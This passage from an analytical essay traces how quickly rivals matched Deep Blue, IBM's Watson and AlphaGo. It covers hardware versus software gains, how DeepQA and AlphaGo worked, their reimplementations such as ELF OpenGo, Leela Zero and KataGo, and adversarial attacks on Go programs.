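These speeds can be used to estimate how much of the gain on the Swedish list came from hardware and how much from software. In 2005 the program Shredder 9 passed the human champions on a 1,200 MHz Athlon, roughly a year-2000 machine, for which Hippke's figures imply about 200,000 positions a second. That is 32 times the speed of the 1995 Pentium, or five doublings. Chess programmers usually assume 70 points per doubling, so hardware would account for about 350 of the roughly 550 points that the best programs gained over those ten years, and software for the other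 200. The split is only approximate, because Hippke's results show that a doubling is worth far more on slow machines than on fast ones.

Software accounts for a larger share of the progress when later programs are compared directly with Deep Blue. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chess chip did for one position. At 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue's chips were doing the work of up to about 5 trillion instructions a second. The machine that beat Kramnik had four 3 GHz processor cores. Even at four instructions per clock cycle, it could execute only 48 billion a second, about a hundredth as many.

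Part of that saving came from checking fewer features of each position. Deep Blue's chips took the same time to evaluate a position however many features they checked, so the team had no reason to limit the number. In an ordinary program, every added feature slows the search, so programmers keep only those that improve play enough to make up for the lost speed.

Better search methods also helped. In null-move pruning, the program gives the opponent a free extra move in its search. If its position is still good enough, it can usually abandon the line without a full search. Deep Blue's designers knew of the method but did not think the evidence justified using it. Hydra used it and searched to about 18 plies, against Deep Blue's 12, while examining a similar number of positions per second. If every four plies multiply the number of positions by a thousand, searching six plies deeper by Deep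 Blue's method would mean examining about 30,000 times as many. The two depths are not equivalent, because a pruned search can miss things, and Hydra also had several times as much computing power overall.

Some evidence from the time suggests that much of Deep Blue's play did not depend on its speed. Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, told the New York Times that the PC program Fritz, on a machine a thousand times less powerful, had found 80 percent of Deep Blue's moves within about a minute. Fritz found most of the others after six to eight hours but never found about 1 percent. But many moves in any game are fairly obvious, and the few difficult ones often decide it.

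Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games, some lasting only 30 seconds a side, and keep what works. This takes a great deal of computing, so some of the progress attributed to algorithms in Hippke's experiment also depended on faster computers. An overhang of nine or ten years therefore does not mean that a clever programmer could have written Stockfish in 1997.

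## Watson and the arrival of question answering by another method

The programs that overtook Deep Blue also searched ahead through possible moves, but with better software on cheaper machines. The systems that caught up with IBM's next famous showcase, the quiz player Watson, mostly used a different method.

Watson appeared on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful contestants. The host reads a clue, worded as a statement, and the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the others try. Over two games Watson scored $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

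### How Watson answered a clue

Watson's software, DeepQA, looked for answers in text that IBM had stored in advance, including Wikipedia, dictionaries and novels. It had no internet connection during the match. The Association for Logic Programming's *Natural Language Processing With Prolog in the IBM Watson System* (2011) illustrates the first step with a clue from the category "Poets & Poetry". The clue described a Yukon bank clerk who later published *Songs of a Sourdough* in 1907. The answer is Robert W. Service.

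Watson first parsed the clue to work out its grammar. The parser produced a tree showing that the person who published the book was also the bank clerk. Rules written by the team then picked out the word standing for the answer ("he"), the type of answer (a clerk and, judging by the category, a poet) and any useful relationships, such as the one between the author and the book.

Next, Watson searched its stored text and collected names from the results as candidate answers. For this clue, the candidates might include Service and Jack London, who went to the Yukon in the gold rush and set novels there. Watson kept a long list at this stage because it could not recover a right answer that the search had missed.

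Watson then looked for evidence for each candidate answer. One scoring program might check whether the candidate was a poet, another whether the dates fitted, and another whether any passage connected the candidate with a bank. Jack London would score well on the Yukon but badly on the book. Welty's IBM slides, *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson*, give the totals for one question as hundreds of possible answers, thousands of pieces of evidence and hundreds of thousands of scores.

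The final version of Watson had 50 evidence scorers. Brown, Epstein and colleagues reported in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (2013) that Watson answered 71.1 percent of 3,508 previously unseen clues correctly with all of them and 50.0 percent with none. Removing any single scorer never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Watson's skill therefore came from many small improvements, and a rival would have had to rebuild a lot of them to copy it.

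A statistical model, trained on thousands of old clues with known answers, combined each candidate's scores into a confidence figure. Watson took the candidate with the highest confidence as its answer, then decided whether to buzz.

Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, set out how it made that decision. The simplest case arises when both opponents have already answered wrongly. Let c be Watson's confidence, and let W₊, W₋ and W₀ be its chances of winning the match after a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer. Watson should buzz if

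c × W₊ + (1 − c) × W₋ > W₀,

which is the same as

c > (W₀ − W₋) / (W₊ − W₋).

If those chances are 62, 55 and 60 percent, the threshold is 5/7, or about 71 percent. When the opponents can still answer, the calculation must also account for what they might do. For a typical contestant early in a game, Tesauro and colleagues found a threshold of 42 to 44 percent for the first buzz, probably because staying silent lets an opponent score.

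Watson's best-known mistake came in the final round, in the category "US Cities", when it answered "Toronto" and added five question marks. The right answer was Chicago. Watson had correctly estimated that its confidence was low, but the rules require every contestant to answer in the final round.

### What it took to build and how good it was

About two dozen researchers built Watson in under four years, according to Brown and colleagues. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* says five years, perhaps counting from 2006, when David Ferrucci, its leader, proposed the project. The team wrote more than 500,000 lines of code and ran over 7,000 experiments on a cluster of several hundred servers.

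A single processor took 20 to 30 minutes on average to answer a question, and nearly two hours for the slowest. Candidate answers and evidence can be scored separately, so the work divides well. For the match, IBM spread it across 90 servers with 2,880 processor cores, which cut the time to about three seconds. Two hours divided perfectly among 2,880 cores would be 2.5 seconds.

Watson's practice record is better evidence of its strength than a match of only two games. In autumn 2010 it played 55 games against former contestants who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's annual Tournament of Champions. It won 39 of them, or 71 percent, so it was clearly better than most champions.

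Some of those wins had little to do with answering questions. In simulations by Tesauro and colleagues, Watson won 50 percent of games with simple rules for betting, choosing clues and buzzing, and 70 percent with its best strategies. It was also very quick on the buzzer. The 71.1 percent accuracy figure is therefore a better measure of how well a computer could answer questions than the match score.

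### What IBM hoped to sell

Before the match, Ferrucci (2010) listed three aims in *Building Watson*: advancing science, being useful to IBM's customers and capturing the public's imagination as "The Next Deep Blue". The customers he had in mind worked in fields such as government, law, publishing and healthcare, and had large amounts of text that ordinary databases could not search well. Ferrucci (2013) recalled that company executives and major clients sat in the audience when Watson won at IBM's laboratory in January 2011, a month before the broadcast.

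IBM also had hardware to sell. Deep Blue had depended on chips that could only play chess, whereas Watson ran on Power 750 servers, a midrange product that any business could buy. IT Jungle, a trade publication, reported that IBM had switched Watson from supercomputer parts to these servers the year before, knowing that the match would be a huge "infomercial" for the range.

Medicine soon became Watson's main application. Days after the broadcast, IBM announced that it would adapt the system for doctors, working with the speech-recognition company Nuance and two university medical schools.

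The largest early project was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which started work with IBM in 2012 on a system to advise on cancer treatment. The University of Texas System's auditors later found that the centre had spent $62 million on the project, about $39 million of it on IBM, without putting the system into use with patients. The auditors examined contracts and spending and did not judge the science, so their review does not show how much of the failure was technical. They did note that nobody had connected the system to the hospital's new electronic records.

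IBM developed a second product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. According to the documents, doctors had trained the system on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. Results from a hospital group in India looked better, with Watson for Oncology agreeing with a panel of specialists in 93 percent of 638 breast cancer cases. But this agreement does not show that patients did better or that the specialists needed the advice.

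IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health data companies. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of the resulting business to the investment firm Francisco Partners for more than $1 billion, according to press reports. IBM's company history now describes Watson's use in banking, weather forecasting and water conservation, and does not mention cancer. It says roughly 70 percent of the world's financial institutions use Watson. That figure is hard to interpret because IBM gave the Watson name to many products that had little to do with the quiz machine.

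### Why winning a quiz said little about hospitals

There was a sensible argument for trying medicine. Brown and colleagues pointed out that, outside a quiz show, a system can offer several answers with evidence for each and leave the choice to a person. A doctor could ignore a bad suggestion and might benefit from one she had not considered.

The quiz had advantages that a cancer clinic lacks. Every old clue came with a known answer, so the team had plenty of training examples and could test each change on clues that nobody on the team had read. Oncologists often disagree about the best treatment, and it can take years to find out who was right. Watson could also stay silent when it was unsure, and it lost only points when it answered wrongly.

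Quiz facts are also easier to find than facts about a patient. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* that systems like DeepQA rely heavily on finding the same information in several sources. Dozens of books and articles cover a famous poet's career, but a patient's reaction to a drug may appear only once, in a doctor's shorthand.

### Matching Watson without copying it

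YodaQA, an open-source system from 2015, was the closest thing to a copy of DeepQA. It combined websites, databases and Wikipedia in a similar way. Most researchers chose simpler designs.

Jordan Boyd-Graber, a computer scientist, got the idea for his system QANTA from watching Watson win, according to Maryland Today. QANTA played quiz bowl, a student competition with questions several sentences long. Each question starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones, and a player may interrupt at any point. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong interruption loses 5. QANTA used one program to guess the answer as the words arrived and another to decide when the guess was good enough to buzz.

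On 2 October 2015, less than five years after Watson's win, QANTA beat Jennings in an exhibition match in Seattle. UMIACS (2015), the University of Maryland institute where much of the team worked, gives the score as 300–160, while the University of Colorado Boulder's *Quiz Bowl robot wins match with Jeopardy champ* gives 300–165. Four students and two professors built the system.

This was not a reproduction of Watson, however, because quiz bowl is a different game and QANTA's record in it was mixed. According to *Quizbowl* (2019), a paper by the QANTA team, the system lost 145–345 at a national tournament in 2016 and won 260–215 there a year later after a redesign. The team's guessers also relied heavily on old questions. In one test, 17.9 percent of the questions had an answer that never appeared in the training data. One model correctly answered "turbulence" to a question, then gave a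 wrong answer when the researchers replaced the word "phenomenon" with "event".

In 2017 Chen and colleagues at Stanford and Facebook replaced most of DeepQA's steps with two. Their system, DrQA, first picked five of English Wikipedia's five million articles by comparing their words and word pairs with those in the question. A neural network then read the articles and estimated how likely each word was to be the first or last word of the answer. The network learned from examples, so nobody had to write 50 separate scoring programs. The search was still a weak point, because the network could not find an answer that was missing from the five articles. On four sets of test questions, the articles contained the answer between 70 and 86 percent of the time.

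By 2020 such systems had become small. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber et al., 2021) describes a contest that Google researchers and others ran that year for programs that had to contain all the knowledge they used. One track allowed about 6 gigabytes for everything, including the software, and another about 500 megabytes. One team saved space by dropping passages from Wikipedia pages with fewer than 40 views a month, with no loss of accuracy. The contest shows that storage was no longer the obstacle, but not that a home computer could match Watson in 2020, because the questions came from Google users and were plainer than *Jeopardy!* clues.

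General language models also removed the search step. A model trained to predict text has to learn many facts, because they help it guess the next word. It can then answer questions from its parameters alone, as GPT-3 did with trivia in 2020. In *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT* (2023), O'Leary gave the clues from Watson's match to OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Both were about as accurate as Watson on the clues where Watson had been confident. Neither company had built its model to play quizzes. This puts the lag for large companies at about twelve years, though the clues had been public since 2011 and may have been in the models' training data.

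### Quiz answers on a home computer

In *Let's Play Jeopardy! with LLMs* (2024), Looney tested several language models on old clues, running the smaller ones on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. He called Watson a major achievement for 2011 but "a weekend project" in 2024.

Noever and McKee (2026) report much larger tests in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*. They ran Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024, on 529,939 clues from 41 seasons of the show. The compressed model takes up 9 gigabytes and finished in about 4.6 hours on a single workstation graphics card, usually taking less than a second per clue. They also tested five open models on a smaller sample, chosen to balance difficulty and question type.

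| System | Clues | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | 3,508 unseen clues | 71.1% |
| Watson | Clues from the 2011 match | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sample of 1,384 | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sample of 1,384 | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | All 529,939 | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8,950 clues broadcast from 2025 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 300 clues broadcast from 2025 | 95% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The full run counted only answers worded much like the official one, which Noever and McKee think lowered the model's score by 3 to 5 points. On the sample, a second language model also accepted correct answers with different wording. Allowing for this, Qwen2.5-14B was about level with Watson. September 2024 is therefore a reasonable date for Watson-level answering on a single ordinary computer, about thirteen and a half years after the broadcast. Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B had come close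 two months earlier, and older models that Noever and McKee did not test may also have been good enough.

Qwen2.5-14B could not have memorised the clues from 2025, because Alibaba released the model before they were written. Its score fell by only two points, so it must have learned the underlying facts. The result for Claude Opus 4.8 is less clear, because it is newer and its training data may have included some of those clues.

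Watson could answer some clues written after it was built, though Noever and McKee say it would score zero on them. Brown and colleagues tested it on unseen clues, and its practice games used episodes that had not yet aired. Its stored text could not cover later events, but most new clues ask about earlier ones.

The tests did not involve buzzing or betting either, and a model with Watson's accuracy could still lose the game. If all clues were worth the same, a player who answered every clue and got 67 percent right would earn 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34 of a clue's value per clue. A player who answered only 70 percent of the clues, with 90 percent accuracy, would earn 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.56. Watson's confidence estimates were therefore a large part of its strength. Qwen2.5-14B also managed only 58 percent on wordplay, for which IBM had written special procedures. *Special Questions and techniques*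 (2012) describes one for clues with rhyming answers, such as "Moon tune" for a song about the Earth's satellite.

### What a count of copies would have missed

Someone who tracked the spread of Watson's ability by counting copies of DeepQA would have found YodaQA in 2015 and might have stopped worrying. By 2024, models with the same ability could be downloaded for free, and they took almost nothing from IBM's design. Only the broad definition of reproduction, which accepts any method, counts these models as reproductions.

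The same problem affects attempts at control. Suppose that in 2011 a government had considered Watson's ability dangerous, made IBM keep DeepQA's code and design secret, and restricted sales of large server clusters. This would have made YodaQA harder to build and might have discouraged a few similar projects at other companies, but it would not have stopped anyone from downloading Wikipedia or training a neural network. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to produce a general-purpose model, and its quiz skill was a by-product. A regulator looking for Watson imitators would have had no reason to examine it, whereas one that tested new models of any design on quiz questions would have noticed its ability.

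Restrictions on a design can still delay others when copying is the quickest way to gain an ability, as it may be in the first few years. Watson's history cannot be used to estimate that delay, because IBM published detailed papers on how DeepQA worked and few people tried to rebuild it.

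## AlphaGo and the programs rebuilt from its papers

AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. The programs that caught up with it mostly copied its design, unlike most of the systems that caught up with Watson. DeepMind had published the method in the journal *Nature* six weeks before the match, but it kept AlphaGo's code and trained parameters private, so imitators had to rebuild the program from the paper.

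### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves in a typical position and about 150 moves in a game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Deep Blue's method of searching widely and scoring positions with a handwritten formula did not work for Go because there were too many sequences of moves to search and nobody knew how to write a good formula.

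AlphaGo used neural networks to choose moves and evaluate positions. Its policy network suggested promising moves in a given position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's next move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for other groups' programs. DeepMind then trained a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself and adjusting its parameters to favor moves that led to wins. The copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games.

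The value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the outcomes. Its error on new games was about twice its error on the training set. The team fixed this by having AlphaGo play 30 million games against itself and taking a single position from each, a method that anyone who read the paper could use from the start.

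A method called Monte Carlo tree search combined the networks. Go programs had used it for years. The program explores one line of play at a time and keeps a record of how each move has turned out so far. At each position it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √(N_all) / (1 + N),

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the policy network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and N_all is the number of tries for all moves in that position. The constant c controls how much the program explores.

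Suppose the search has tried 100 lines. Move A has an average result of 0.55, a probability of 0.4 and 80 tries, while move B has 0.50, 0.1 and 10 tries. With the constant c at 1.5, A's total is 0.624 and B's is 0.636, so the program tries B next even though A has done better. With c at 0.5, the totals are 0.575 and 0.545, so it tries A. A badly chosen constant can therefore make the program overlook good moves or waste time on bad ones.

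At the end of each line of play it searched, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game that a cruder policy played to the end. When the search ended, it played the move it had tried most often. On a single machine, it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, learned only by playing itself, starting from random moves. It used a single network in place of the separate policy and value networks, and it no longer played quick games to the finish. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network suggests, DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search and to predict the winner. The improved network then made the next search better. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the Seoul version 100–0.

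*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero in December 2017. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero did not require each new network to beat the old one by a clear margin before replacing it, or exploit the symmetry of the Go board. It used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40.

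Each removal left imitators with less to rebuild, but training took more computing power. DeepMind trained the 2016 networks in about a month on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). For AlphaZero it used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips (TPUs) to play games and 64 to train the network. The figure for AlphaGo Zero is less certain. DeepMind reported using 64 GPUs to train the network but did not describe the machines that played the games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, puts those at around 2,000 TPUs.

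A rough calculation supports that estimate. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. At about 200 moves a game and the reported 2.5 moves a second per machine, DeepMind would have needed about 1,500 machines. That matches the estimate if each machine had one TPU, and the total would be higher if each had more.

The programs came to need much less hardware to play over the same period. The version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The Seoul version used 48 TPUs. AlphaGo Master, which beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, needed only four TPUs in a single machine, as did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. DeepMind (2017) gave the Seoul version an Elo rating of about 3,700, Master about 4,800 and AlphaGo Zero over 5,000.

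### What Seoul was for, and how Asia read it

AlphaGo had already beaten a professional, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match, but DeepMind kept the result quiet until the *Nature* paper appeared. The Seoul match had a stronger opponent, a far larger audience and a $1 million prize, which DeepMind gave to charities and Go organisations after AlphaGo won.

DeepMind wanted people to see AlphaGo as evidence for a general way of learning. According to the historian Hansen Hsu's *AI and Play, Part 2* (2020), the company's researchers argued that the same techniques would lead to more general AI and had uses in science. They also cited a move in the second game, which commentators first took for a mistake, as a sign that AI can be creative. AlphaZero made the claim of generality more convincing because it learned three games with one algorithm.

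Google stood to benefit from a better reputation. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) noted in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* that Google's market value grew by about 70 percent, or more than $350 billion, in the three years after the match. They accepted that AlphaGo did not cause all of this growth.

The match had a political effect in East Asia, where Go has long been associated with learning and refinement. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher and author, called AlphaGo's victories a "Sputnik moment" for the region, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. South Korea soon announced $860 million in AI funding. Within weeks of the match, scientists at a Beijing forum said a Chinese team would challenge AlphaGo by the end of the year (Fortune, 2016). In July 2017 the Chinese government set goals of matching the United States in AI by 2020 and building a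 $150 billion AI industry by 2030.

The link to spending is stronger for South Korea than for China, where several things were happening at once. According to Fortune (2017), the search company Baidu launched an AI laboratory with the state planning agency in March 2017, two months before Ke Jie lost. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba were also competing with one another in AI. *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* (Yang, 2017) described all three as answering a call from Beijing.

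Google held AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. It was the company's largest public event with the Chinese government since it moved its search engine out of mainland China in 2010, and many observers saw it as an attempt to return to the Chinese market.

### Tencent's Fine Art and Japan's DeepZenGo

Tencent, a Chinese internet and games company, produced the first strong rival, Fine Art. The team's leader, Liu Yongsheng, told the AI news site Synced (2017) that on 28 January 2016, the day *Nature* printed the AlphaGo paper, a Tencent vice-president asked him about building a Go program. Liu's first demonstration, which played like an intermediate amateur, was ready on 4 March, five days before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol began in Seoul. Tencent approved the full project at the end of March, and Quartz dates the program's start to that month. The paper therefore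 seems to have prompted the idea, and the match may have helped the project win approval.

Fine Art passed the level of a strong amateur by the end of June and beat its first professional online on 23 August. On 28 November it won five of six games against Park Junghwan, then South Korea's top player. By March 2017 it had won 16 of 21 games against Ke Jie, according to China Daily (2017). That month it won all 11 of its games at a computer Go tournament in Tokyo, which DeepMind did not enter.

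Liu said that Fine Art's architecture more or less followed the *Nature* paper, with a policy network, a value network and the same kind of search, trained on human games and self-play. The 13-person team had to work out how to make the value network more accurate and how to generate better practice games. Unlike most imitators, Tencent owned a popular Go website where professionals played, and the team relied on them to find Fine Art's mistakes once ordinary opponents could no longer beat it. Liu did not credit the program's success to computing power, because he said it used less hardware in play than DeepMind had reported for AlphaGo.

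DeepZenGo, the runner-up in Tokyo, was the successor to Zen, a commercial program by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima that had won the same tournament three times. Zen already had a strong tree search, so it mainly needed neural networks. Liu said the program had gained them during the previous year and now had an excellent record against professionals. It is hard to tell how much DeepZenGo took from DeepMind's paper, because Ojima's code is closed and other groups had published networks that predicted Go moves before AlphaGo appeared.

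Tanksley and Wunsch wrote that attempts to copy AlphaGo "really went nowhere" until AlphaGo Zero, because few people could get hundreds of thousands of expert games. That may be true of volunteers, but Fine Art shows that the 2016 paper was enough for a well-funded company.

### Facebook's ELF OpenGo

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, the best documented of the rebuilt programs. An early version played four professionals ranked third, fifth, 23rd and 30th in the world. The program ran on a single GPU with 50 seconds a move, while its opponents had no time limit. Facebook paid the players and offered them a significant bonus for winning. ELF OpenGo won all 20 games. If its chance of winning each game had been below 86 percent, the probability of winning all 20 would have been less than 5 percent. That puts it at least 300 Elo points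 above the four players, which is much firmer evidence of its strength than Deep Blue's six games against Kasparov provided.

Facebook could not have repeated the training of that version exactly, because it changed the code during the run. The team then trained a final model from scratch on 2,000 Nvidia V100 data-centre GPUs, which took about 16 days and produced 20 million games. After nine days, the model played better than the best humans. It eventually won 60 percent of its games against the version that had beaten the professionals.

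DeepMind's papers supplied the network design, the training loop and most of the settings. Tanksley and Wunsch wrote that DeepMind had withheld the network architecture, but this goes too far, since Tian and colleagues took their 20-layer-block design from the papers. The main things missing were smaller details:

- the constant c in the search formula;
- a setting that keeps parallel searches from all exploring the same line;
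- the number of past games that AlphaZero learned from at any one time.

Facebook had to find c and the parallel-search setting by experiment. It compared three values of c in shortened training runs, and 1.5 was clearly the best. It also compared seven values of the parallel-search setting. Values of 0.5 and 1 worked about equally well, while the others lost more often. For the number of past games, it used 500,000, as AlphaGo Zero had.

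Using different hardware caused other problems. GPUs were slower than TPUs for this work, so the team ran 32 groups of games on each GPU and processed many positions at once, which brought each GPU to roughly half the speed of a TPU. At first the team copied AlphaGo Zero's practice of stopping all games whenever a new network was ready. When it switched to AlphaZero's approach of letting them continue, it produced games more than five times as fast. In one experiment, an accidental error in weighting made the policy network learn too slowly, and the program got stuck at amateur level.

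On 2 May 2018, about six and a half months after DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero paper, Facebook released the code and a trained model for a Go program that had beaten professionals. Anyone could then start from that program without paying for its training.

### Volunteers with borrowed computers

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer who had already written chess and Go programs, built Leela Zero by following the AlphaGo Zero paper. He did not have thousands of TPUs, so volunteers ran his software on their own computers. The software downloaded the latest network, played games with it and sent the results to a central server, where Pascutto trained the next network.

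The AlphaGo Zero paper gave Gian-Carlo Pascutto the design and training method for Leela Zero. He and his contributors had to find the computing power and catch their own mistakes, and bugs slowed the first 10 to 15 percent of the training run. In April 2018, Leela Zero was the strongest open-source Go program apart from Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which beat it 980 games to 18 in a test match. Leela Zero improved partly by learning from games generated by the networks Facebook had released, and it eventually passed ELF OpenGo using a network twice as deep.

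Leela Chess Zero used the same arrangement to reproduce AlphaZero's chess results. Its volunteers had two advantages over the Go project. DeepMind had trained the chess version in hours, while the strongest AlphaGo Zero took 40 days, and free chess programs such as Stockfish were very strong opponents of known strength. The AlphaZero paper described the method in enough detail to build a similar system, but the group had to make assumptions about what it left out. Contributors debated fixes on a public forum, and some used free GPU time from Google's Colab service. The program beat its first grandmaster in April 2018. In February 2019, fourteen months after the AlphaZero paper, it won a cup competition against the leading chess programs, including conventional ones descended from Deep Blue's approach.

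Donated computing worked because self-play is easy to divide among many computers. A volunteer's computer can play a complete game without contacting the others, and the server can use the results in any order. Training one large neural network is harder to spread over home computers, because the machines must keep exchanging updates. The success of the Leela projects is therefore weak evidence that volunteers could train a large language model.

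### KataGo and the cost of training

David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, found that most of the computing power these projects used was unnecessary. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that his program, KataGo, became slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on an average of about 27 V100 GPUs. KataGo won 239, 246 and 254 games in three 400-game matches against Facebook's final ELF OpenGo model.

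| Program | Hardware | Training time | Total | Games played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first version | About 2,000 TPUs (estimate) | 3 days | About 16 TPU-years | 4.9 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, strongest version | About 2,000 TPUs (estimate) | 40 days | About 220 TPU-years | 29 million |
| ELF OpenGo, final model | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13 to 14 days | 74 GPU-years | Up to 20 million |
| KataGo, first main run | Up to 28 V100 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years | 4.2 million |

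The comparison between ELF OpenGo and KataGo is sound because both used the same type of chip and they played each other. AlphaGo Zero's figures depend on the TPU estimate and leave out the chips that trained its network. A TPU did roughly 2.5 times as much self-play work as one of Facebook's GPUs, so 16 TPU-years equal about 40 GPU-years. AlphaGo Zero never played either program, and neither has been shown to match the 40-day version.

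Wu took the basic loop from DeepMind's papers and looked for waste in it. Learning to judge who is winning takes many games, because each game gives the network only one result, while learning good moves takes long searches. DeepMind used the same length of search for both purposes. KataGo did a long search on a random quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, and learned its move choices only from the long ones. This let it play more games with the same computing power.

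KataGo also learned more from each game by predicting not only the winner but also the final score and which player would own each point on the board. Errors in the ownership predictions showed which parts of the board the network had misjudged, so training could correct them more directly than with the winner alone. Wu also gave the network basic facts about the position, such as whether a group of stones had a safe escape.

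Wu tested each change by leaving it out of a two-day training run, which then needed between 1.25 and 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 9, well short of the 50-fold saving over ELF OpenGo. Wu suspected that some of the changes become more valuable in longer runs, and that differences in software and equipment explain part of the rest.

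Wu's Go-specific changes, the extra predictions and the hints about basic tactics, account for a factor of about 2.6 in the 9-fold gain. DeepMind had removed that kind of human knowledge to show that a general method could do without it. Wu wanted a strong Go program at a price he could afford, so he put some of it back. A showcase meant to prove something other than low cost can therefore make an ability look more expensive than it is.

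The saving also came unusually fast. KataGo's result came about ten months after Facebook trained its first strong version, so the computing power needed halved roughly every two months, compared with Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 8.4 months for language models. This was a single improvement by a talented engineer in a field where few people had tried to reduce computing power, so it does not establish a trend. KataGo's later networks took over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times the original run, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

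### The lag, worked two ways

How long the first rival took to match AlphaGo depends on what counts as beating professionals. Fine Art beat a professional online five months after the Seoul match. Its 5–1 record against Park Junghwan is more comparable to AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, and it reached that record eight and a half months after Seoul, or ten months after the *Nature* paper. These were informal online games, and the time controls may have favored the computer. If only arranged matches with generous thinking time and strong incentives count, the first rival was ELF OpenGo in April 2018, 25 months after the Seoul match.

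Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against professionals, while Tencent's Fine Art was winning about three-quarters of its games. Tencent had matched the version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul, but not this newer one.

The clearest date for home use is Facebook's release in May 2018, nearly 26 months after the Seoul match. The program ran on one GPU, and Tian and colleagues expected similar speed from the RTX 2060, an ordinary gaming card. The first release took some technical skill to use. In February 2019 Facebook released a Windows version that it said Go players could use as a training partner, so the lag for people without programming experience was about 35 months. An older program of Pascutto's, also called Leela, was free to download with a neural network as early as February 2017. Its website rated it above the top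 amateur rank on suitable hardware, but it had no comparable record against professionals.

By either date, home use came much sooner than in chess, where it took nine and a half years. One reason was that DeepMind published AlphaGo's methods. Another was that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue, ran on general AI chips similar to those already in gaming computers.

People could now also train a program at home. Wu noted in his paper that several people had used his code to train programs from scratch to strong amateur level in a few days on a single GPU. These programs were far weaker than AlphaGo, but training them required no help from a large company.

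### Weaknesses the programs share

All these comparisons measure performance against opponents who play normal Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which they chose as the strongest publicly available system. The program did not play Go well, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It steered the game towards an unusual arrangement of stones in which KataGo failed to notice that a large group was in danger until it was too late to save it.

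The same strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never trained on. Human players could learn it and win without a computer's help. The programs may share the weakness because they all learned mainly by playing themselves, and such games rarely contain the unusual arrangement. Tian and colleagues had already found another shared weakness. ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders, which are forced capturing sequences that human beginners learn from a few examples, and DeepMind had reported that AlphaGo Zero learned them very late.

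KataGo's developer tried to repair the larger weakness by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reported that an adapted attack won 65 percent of games against a version from December 2023. The developer added more examples in February 2024, but a further adaptation won 56 percent against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 lines a move, close to the roughly 80,000 that ELF OpenGo used to beat professionals. The repairs helped, since the original attack had won nearly every game, but KataGo still lost most games to an opponent that ordinary programs would beat easily.

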